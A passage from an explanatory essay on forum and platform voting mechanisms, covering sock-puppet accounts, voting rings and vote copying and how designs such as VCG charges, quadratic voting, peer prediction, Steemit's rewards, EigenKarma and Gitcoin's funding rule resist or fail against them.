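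Some users took advantage of this within hours. One publicly offered to upvote all of anyone's posts in return for the same favour, and another accepted. They filled a thread with empty comments and upvoted them, gaining about 100 tokens each, but other users downvoted the comments and wiped out the gains. One of the pair later appeared on the leaderboard with more than $500, and other users suspected the two of upvoting drafts that only they could see.

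The organisers reported a ring of three accounts, one of them openly named as a sock puppet. They confiscated all of the ring's tokens and fined each account 1,000 more. After one member wrote a mock legal appeal, an organiser reduced the penalties by counting only the tokens that the two main users had earned from top-level posts and subtracting 50. That left one with 114 tokens and the other with −22.

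The exchange was playful, but policing the votes put off one user who valued anonymity. The organisers had said they would check for suspicious voting at the end of the week and identify voters only if something looked seriously wrong. The user stayed away for the rest of the week, and later decided to stop posting controversial opinions on the site.

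## Defending the rule against fake accounts, voting rings and copied votes

Organisers easily spotted the voting ring in Good Heart week because it worked in the open. A ring that hid its coordination could do more damage. Charges, budgets and peer scores all depend on each account belonging to a different person who votes independently.

### What a second account is worth

A user with a second account can avoid the pivotal charge on a large report. Suppose Ana values pinning a post at 1 point and Cal values it at −7. If Ana reports 10, the site pins the post and charges her 7, so she ends up 6 points worse off. If she reports 10 from each of two accounts, the total is 20 − 7 = 13. Removing either account would still leave a total of 3, so neither is pivotal and neither pays. The post is pinned, Ana gains 1 point and Cal loses 7.

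Two allies can do the same with one account each, as when Ana and Ben both report 100 in the earlier example. In general, a group of accounts pays nothing if it would still win without any one of its members. Eleven accounts can therefore beat Cal by reporting just over 0.7 each, which wouldn't look suspicious.

The trick can cost Ana money if the opposition is stronger than she expects. If Cal reports −15, Ana's two accounts still win, but each is now pivotal and pays 5. Ana can avoid these payments by reporting 1,000 from each account. Cal can then open a second account and report −3,000 from both, also for free. The result depends on who types the larger number, as it would if the site charged nothing.

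Quadratic prices also fail when one person can open several accounts. Ten votes cost 100 points from one account, but only 10 points in total when ten accounts cast one each. If opening an account costs f points, the cheapest way to cast x votes is to spread them evenly over x/√f accounts, for a total cost of 2x√f. With f = 4, ten votes take five accounts and cost 40 points, and twenty votes take ten accounts and cost 80. Each vote costs 4 points however many the person buys, which brings back the problems of a constant price.

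Splitting x votes between two accounts saves points only if f, the cost of an extra account, is less than x²/2. To remove the gain from splitting for anyone casting up to ten votes, a site would have to make an extra account cost at least 50 points.

Real people can also form a ring under quadratic voting. If ten readers with the same valuation agree to count one another's benefits, each buys ten times as many votes as they would alone. Secret votes make this agreement hard to enforce because each member would rather let the others pay, but that problem doesn't arise when one person controls all ten accounts.

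Peer scoring rewards a ring for agreeing on anything that varies from post to post. Suppose its members toss one coin for each post and all vote the way it lands. On the forum where 80 percent of posts are good, honest readers average 0.205 under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. Ring members average 0.5 when the site compares them with one another and 0 when it compares them with honest readers, so they score above 0.205 if more than 41 percent of their comparisons are with one another. A ring of three is enough on a post with five voters. A site can leave posts with few voters unscored, but that gives those voters no reason to be careful.

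### False names in auctions

The computer scientist Makoto Yokoo and colleagues began studying the use of false names in auctions of several items in the late 1990s. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives an example of the problem they found. A rival offers 5 for two items together. Someone who values each item at 4 could bid 8 for the pair, win and pay 5. If they instead use two names, each bidding 4 for a different item, both names win and each pays 5 − 4 = 1, for a total of 2.

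Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction rule can both be false-name-proof, meaning that bidders gain nothing by using false names, and always produce an efficient result, according to *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011). *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value. This limit is 100 percent for one item, where the second-price auction is already false-name-proof, and about 18 percent for ten.

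In some auctions of several items, bidders can't gain by using false names under the ordinary VCG rule. Yokoo and colleagues showed that this holds if the amount a bidder adds to the best achievable total never increases as other bidders join. The pinning vote doesn't meet this condition. With only Cal voting, the best achievable total is 0, because the site leaves the post unpinned. Ana's first report of 10 raises the total to 3 and her second raises it to 13, so her first account adds 3 and her second adds 10.

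People may also abandon accounts that owe money. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies bidders who drop some of their false names after they learn the results and the payments. Forum users would only have to stop logging in to those accounts. The site could take the largest possible charge from each account before the vote and refund any excess afterwards. But if new accounts start with free credits, a person who opens fake accounts risks only the credits the site gave them.

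### Payments that resist collusion

In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) looked for peer-prediction payments that colluding reviewers can't exploit. In their example, Alice reviews a plumber who she thinks has an 80 percent chance of being good. A good plumber satisfies 90 percent of customers and a bad one satisfies 15 percent. The site compares her review with another customer's and pays her $1.54 if both are positive, $2.62 if both are negative, and nothing if they differ.

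If the other customer is honest, Alice expects to earn about $1 more by telling the truth than by lying. But honest customers average only about $1.40, and they would get $2.62 every time if they all agreed to complain whatever happened.

Jurca and Faltings prevent this by comparing each review with three others and making the main payment only if exactly two of the three agree with it. Four customers who all complain therefore do not get the main payment. The site also pays a small amount to anyone who contradicts three identical reviews, so each member of the ring has a reason to leave it. Honest customers still get paid often enough, because even good plumbers sometimes do bad work. By their formula, the main payments in this example are about $6.30 for a positive review and $12.40 for a negative one, which averages roughly $1.80 per honest review. Any such rule needs at least four reviews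 to work.

This stops rings whose members all follow the same plan. If members can follow different plans, some dishonest equilibria always remain, but the site can ensure that each one leaves at least one member worse off than honesty would. If members share their impressions after seeing the plumber's work, no payment can make honesty strictly better than lying for every member. If all the reviewers join the ring and share their earnings, they will give whichever answers pay most.

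If enough reviewers stay out of the ring and its members can't pay one another, the site can often set payments that make honesty each member's best choice, whatever the rest of the ring does. This is impossible when the ring includes more than half the reviewers. Jurca and Faltings randomly generated 5,000 cases and found payments that resisted a ring of half the reviewers in more than 95 percent of them. Protection against a ring of less than a third of the reviewers cost almost nothing extra, but the cost rose exponentially as the ring grew beyond that.

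One person with many accounts is harder to deter, because that person cares only about the accounts' total earnings. Jurca and Faltings prove that a single honest review from someone else is enough in theory to deter this person, even one who writes all the other reviews. The payments then work like a proper scoring rule for predicting the honest review, but they become very expensive once the person controls more than half the accounts. The proof also assumes that each account has its own experience of the plumber. A forum user with ten accounts reads a post once and has one opinion, so the proof doesn't cover the most common kind of fake voting.

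### Steemit's paid votes

Steemit, a blogging site that launched in 2016, pays users in its own currency, STEEM, for writing posts and voting on them. Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, worked out the rules from the site's source code and studied its records from March 2016 to August 2018.

A vote's weight was proportional to the STEEM the voter had locked up on the site. Users who withdrew it received it in thirteen weekly instalments. Each full-strength vote used about 2 percent of a user's voting power, which recovered by 20 percentage points a day, so a user could cast about ten such votes a day. Each post collected votes for seven days and then received a share of a daily pool of about 53,800 STEEM, worth roughly $135,000 at the exchange rate in the study. The author received 75 percent of a post's reward, and the voters shared the rest.

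Early voters received more. If a post had votes of total weight b before a user added a vote of weight r, and finished with a total of T, the user's share of the voters' money was

(√(b + r) − √b) / √T.

Suppose four users with equal weight vote for a post that earns $100, which leaves $25 for the voters.

| Order of voting | Share of the voters' money | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | $12.50 |
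| Second | 21% | $5.18 |
| Third | 16% | $3.97 |
| Fourth | 13% | $3.35 |

The formula rewards people for finding posts that others will like later. It also encourages them to vote before reading, so Steemit penalised votes in the first 30 minutes. A user who voted after one minute kept a thirtieth of their payment, and the author got the rest. Li and Palanisamy found that voting peaked six seconds after a post appeared and again at 30 minutes and 3 seconds, just after the penalty ended.

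The penalty did not discourage authors from voting for themselves, because the money they forfeited as voters came back to them as authors. For example, a user whose vote directs $10 from the pool keeps the whole $10 by voting for their own post, but gets at most $2.50 as the only voter on someone else's post.

Selling the vote is better still, because the author gains $7.50 from a $10 vote and could pay the seller up to that much, while the seller also keeps the $2.50. To find such sales, Li and Palanisamy searched for payments whose only message was a link to the sender's own recent post, then checked whether the recipient voted for that post within seven days of its publication. Of 18.2 million currency transfers, 2.9 million fitted this pattern, or just over 16 percent by number, not by value.

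The busiest recipient made 113,068 such sales and earned nearly $1 million, or about $9 a sale. Many of the suspected sellers were bots with names containing words such as "boost" or "upvote". Large investors rented voting weight to these bots, and one investor earned more than $1.5 million this way. The count could include some innocent payments, and it misses sales paid for in another currency.

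Steemit's weighting gave some protection against fake accounts. Ten accounts with 100 STEEM each had the same weight as one account with 1,000, and the square-root formula gave them the same total payment if they voted one after another. But real users could still sell their votes, and because all votes were public, buyers could check that they had got what they paid for.

These findings describe the site as it was in August 2018. *SteemOps* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2021) provides records of 509 million votes and 53 million transfers up to November 2019, which researchers could use to repeat the search on newer data.

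### Simulated rings in *A Puff of Steem*

*A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2018) tests whether honest voting puts posts in the right order, using a simplified version of Steemit's voting without the payments. The right order ranks posts by the sum of how much each user likes them. If users hold different amounts of currency, the wrong post can come first. If they all hold the same amount, the order is always right for up to 70 posts, which is the number of full-strength votes a user can cast in seven days. With more posts, users have to cast some votes at reduced strength, and even the top place can be wrong.

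The next test added rings of 1 to 100 users to a group of 100 honest users. Each ring voted only for one post, which nobody liked and which started last in a list of 100. Once a ring passed a certain size, adding a few more members severely damaged the ranking.

The change is sudden because the other posts had similar levels of support. Honest users' opinions of them were random numbers between 0 and 1, so by a rough calculation each post got support worth about 50 full votes, and nearly all fell between 43 and 57. A ring of 40 would therefore leave its post near the bottom, while a ring of 60 would put it first. On a real forum, most readers don't vote on most posts, so a much smaller ring would be enough.

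### Copied votes

Readers who aren't in a ring may still copy one another's votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social influence bias* by randomly altering the ratings of comments on a news site. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A false upvote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average.

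False downvotes attracted more downvotes, but even more readers responded with an upvote to correct them, so they didn't have the opposite effect to false upvotes. Copying therefore helps people who use fake accounts to promote posts more than people who use them to attack posts. The positive bias appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence, asked whether the bias was peculiar to that site.

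A much smaller test on LessWrong was inconclusive. In *LW anchoring experiment*, the writer Gwern used a second account to upvote or downvote new posts by eight authors at random, adding a stock comment such as "downvoted, not enough math". A month later, the average scores of the upvoted and downvoted posts differed by about 10 karma, but with so few posts the difference could have been due to chance.

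Paying readers for agreement gives them another reason to copy votes. On the forum where 80 percent of posts are good and readers judge 90 percent correctly, a reader who dislikes a post and can't see any votes expects another reader to dislike it too. If they can see one honest upvote, that vote cancels out their own opinion, and they should again think there is an 80 percent chance that the post is good and a 74 percent chance that the next reader will like it. A reader paid for matching therefore upvotes, and so does everyone after them, which means one reader's mistake can give a bad post unanimous support.

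Subtracting habitual agreement doesn't remove the reward for copying votes. If everyone copies the first vote on each post, votes on the same post always match, while votes on different posts match 61.5 percent of the time, so the average Dasgupta–Ghosh score is 0.385, nearly twice what honest readers earn. Steemit's payments to early voters had a similar flaw, because they rewarded users for guessing which posts would become popular. One clue was the author's follower count, which was correlated with the author's earnings.

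### Hiding the scores

A site can prevent copying by hiding scores until people have voted, but readers also use scores to decide what to read. In 2026, LessWrong users argued about this trade-off under TurnTrout's post *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*. TurnTrout proposed hiding scores for the first hour after a comment appears, then showing them below the comment. TurnTrout also argued that copying could be stronger on LessWrong than in the 2013 experiment, which didn't make highly rated comments more visible.

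The user habryka replied that people read only a minority of what they scroll past, and that hiding the scores would remove the information they use to choose what to read. The site could still sort by hidden scores, but readers would want to know whether a comment had 2 points or 35.

Hiding scores briefly had more support. One objection was that some readers upvote comments to rescue them from an unlucky early downvote, which they can't do without seeing the score. The site hides comments at −5 by default, so a bad start can be permanent. TurnTrout suggested requiring at least two downvotes before a comment collapses, which would make rescues less necessary.

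Another suggestion was to accept votes only from people who haven't seen the score, or to give those people's votes more weight. A site would have trouble enforcing this, since anyone could look up the score while logged out. It could hide scores from everyone for the first hour and give extra weight to votes cast in that time, but fake accounts could vote then too.

One commenter proposed adding random noise to the displayed scores and checking whose votes followed it. This would repeat the 2013 experiment on every post. If a reader upvotes 70 percent of posts when the noise is positive and 50 percent when it is negative, the site needs about 190 of that reader's votes for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The site could detect copying across the whole forum much sooner. Readers would see inaccurate scores, and the site should tell them about the noise.

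### Identity checks and delayed rewards

Checking passports or phone numbers makes each extra account more expensive, but it also drives away people who value their anonymity, and it doesn't stop real users from trading or selling votes. Some sites instead require new members to earn karma before they can vote. This works only while karma takes effort to earn, and software that writes passable comments reduces that effort. In the quadratic example, if automation cuts the cost of an account from 4 points to 0.04, the price of a vote falls from 4 points to 0.4.

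Delaying rewards gives moderators time to look for voting rings before anyone receives them. Steemit's seven-day wait helped little, because no single authority could remove the posts that bots had promoted. An ordinary forum has moderators who can cancel votes. It can also keep individual votes secret from other users, so that vote buyers can't check whether the votes they paid for were cast.

Searching for voting rings produces false alarms. A forum with 1,000 active users has 499,500 possible pairs. If a test for suspicious mutual voting flags one innocent pair in 10,000, it will flag about 50 pairs of people who may simply like each other's writing. Moderators should treat a match only as a reason to check whether the accounts share other traits, such as voting within seconds of each other.

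### Trust graphs

EigenKarma, a system that volunteers were testing in a few online communities in early 2023, reduces the effect of fake votes by giving each reader their own set of scores for authors. When a reader upvotes someone, the system treats this as a little trust in that person and, indirectly, in the people that person has upvoted. Any number of fake upvotes won't change the scores seen by a reader who has no link to the fake accounts.

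A ring can start to gain influence by earning a link, which takes only one good post. If a member writes a useful guide, every reader who upvotes it also begins to trust the accounts that its author has upvoted, though the reader's other links limit the effect.

The system also has drawbacks for honest users. Newcomers have no links, so few people see what they write. Someone can open a blank account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusts. The developers acknowledged that they could make this harder but could not hide the links perfectly. Critics also worried about groupthink, since readers would mostly see posts that people like them had approved.

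Personal scores don't settle decisions that affect everyone, such as which post to pin. For those, a forum could count trust outwards from its moderators, but this would give the moderators' friends more say. Personal scores also don't make votes honest in the way a pivotal charge does. They only let readers ignore voters whose judgement they have no reason to trust.

### Discounts for connected voters

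If a site knows that two accounts are connected, it can charge them as one voter. When Ana reports 10 from each of two accounts, the site removes both reports and finds that it would not have pinned the post. It therefore charges her 7 points in total, and the second account gains her nothing.

Honest voters can lose out when a site mistakes them for one person. Suppose Ana values pinning a post at 5, Ben values it at 3 and Cal at −7, and the site treats Ana and Ben as one person. It pins the post and splits a charge of 7 between them. Ben pays 3.5 for something worth 3 to him, so he would have done better to report less than 2 and prevent the pinning. If the site had charged them separately, Ben would have paid 2 and had no reason to lie.

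Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, uses a less drastic method. It originally used *quadratic funding*, which adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the result. Ten donations of $1 bring in $100, $90 of it subsidy, while one donation of $10 attracts no subsidy. The platform scales the subsidies to fit its budget, so a project that divides its donations among fake accounts takes money from other projects. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding also overspends when real donors care about one another, because each gives partly on the others' behalf.

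Their alternative gives a subsidy only when donors from different groups support the same project. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they gave to. If ten accounts give $1 each to one project and nothing to any other, they are all in the same group, and the project gets no subsidy. If each account also gives $1 to a second project that none of the others support, the first project's subsidy before scaling is $45, half of what quadratic funding would give.

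By the same calculation, a ring could recover some of its subsidy by also donating to outside projects. If each of the ten accounts gives $1 to the ring's project and spends a share s of its total donations on a different outside project, the subsidy is $90 × s. Giving 10 cents elsewhere recovers only about $8, so a ring has to support other people's projects generously to get much for its own. But donors can still raise a project's subsidy by choosing where else to give, so the rule doesn't make honest donations a dominant strategy.

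From late 2023, Gitcoin let the managers of each funding round choose between the rules or mix them. Of 38 rounds, 32 used the new rule or a mixture, and these distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight volunteer managers. Six complained that quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects, and all eight thought the new rule distributed money better. One said it had reduced problems with fraud and fake accounts.

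The evidence comes from the rule's designers. It shows what managers preferred but doesn't measure how many fake accounts the rule stopped. Gitcoin also used other tools against fraud at the same time. In simulations with 25 donors in five groups, the new rule did at least as well as quadratic funding across the range tested, but the simulated donors were generous to one another rather than dishonest.

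The rule also penalises real agreement. One manager pointed out that donors who independently recognise the same good projects look like a connected group and lose influence. The same would happen to forum readers who share a speciality and upvote the same technical posts. Half the managers also worried that people had less reason to take part, because a small donation no longer guaranteed a project more subsidy.
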